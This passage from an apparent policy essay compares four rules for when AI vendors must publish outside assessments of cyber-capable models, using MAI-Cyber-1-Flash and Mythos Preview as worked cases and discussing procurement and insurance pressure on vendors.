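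The vendor's willingness to act matters just as much. If there were a 60% chance that it would ignore a serious finding, waiting would also no longer be worthwhile. The same is true if the delay lasts more than about ten weeks and each week costs $10 million. With these numbers, a 30-day wait is worthwhile but a 90-day wait is not.

More elaborate modelling does not remove the uncertainty. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and each policy was best in some of them. Permanently controlled access was best in 18.3% of combinations, but that share ranged from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how widely the inputs could vary. These shares aren't probabilities, because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

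### Four ways to write the rule

A government could require publication at different times. The table below estimates what each option would have changed in two real releases, using 30 days as the fixed period.

| Design | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Publish before any release | A public account of the outside assessment by 27 July | A delay of about a week at most |
| Publish before wide release, with gated use meanwhile | No change at launch | No change |
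| Publish within 30 days of release | A public account by 26 August | No change for the first version |
| Publish or explain why not | A public account, or a reason for withholding it | Little change |

**Publishing before any release** would have required little extra work or delay in these two cases. An outsider had already assessed Microsoft's model, so the company mainly needed to publish a proper summary. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says that AISI had early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and AISI's report was out by 14 April, when Willison (2026) discussed it in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. But delaying release by a week might have postponed the discovery of some 2,000 serious flaws, if the partners found their 10,000 at a steady rate over the first month.

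The design has two gaps. A report on dangers alone would not have tested Microsoft's 12-point lead over Mythos, so the rule would also have to cover any benchmark comparison the vendor used to sell the model. Reports also go out of date, as AISI's first one on Mythos Preview soon did. Delaying every update until a new report is published would be impractical, but an update that clearly increases hacking skill should require one.

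**Publishing before wide release** avoids most of the harm to defenders, but when a report is due depends on what counts as "wide". SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft was offering MAI-Cyber-1-Flash through Project Perception, a security product due to enter public preview on 3 August. Microsoft's announcement said that Perception would use the model "soon". The rule might have required a report within a week of launch by SecurityWeek's account, or nothing for months by Microsoft's.

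Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and a vendor could avoid this rule indefinitely by adding customers one at a time. Limiting the number of customers, or how long access can stay restricted, would prevent that. The rule would clearly have applied to Fable 5, whose testers had many findings to report before its public release.

**A fixed deadline after release** would not have prevented Microsoft's mistake, and the company corrected its score almost two weeks before the deadline would have fallen. But the public would have had a useful account of the outside assessment by the end of August. Two days after introducing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI announced in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it had given the model to AISI and CAISI to test its skills and safeguards. Neither institute is known to have published results for that variant. Under a 30-day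 limit, this would have put OpenAI in breach in mid-May, which is a reason to let a vendor use another tester if a government institute is slow.

This design is nearly useless for a dangerous open-weight model, because anyone who wanted a copy would have one by the time a report appeared. The second design works much better for such a model, because publishing the parameters amounts to a wide release from the first day.

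**Publish or explain** is the easiest design for small firms, and it allows for emergencies. If attackers were already exploiting a flaw that a new model could help to fix, a vendor could release the model at once and cite the attacks as its reason. Under this rule, Microsoft might usefully have explained that its assessor had not checked the CyberGym scores, but it could also have cited "commercial confidentiality" and released the model in the same way.

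Customers and insurers could penalise vendors financially for poor explanations. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include auditing requirements when they buy AI systems, and to insist that leading AI companies have explicit insurance for AI risks. A health service could refuse to buy a security model if the vendor had published an excuse instead of test results, and an insurer could charge that vendor more. Neither would need a new law, though a single hospital would have much less influence over Microsoft than a national government would.
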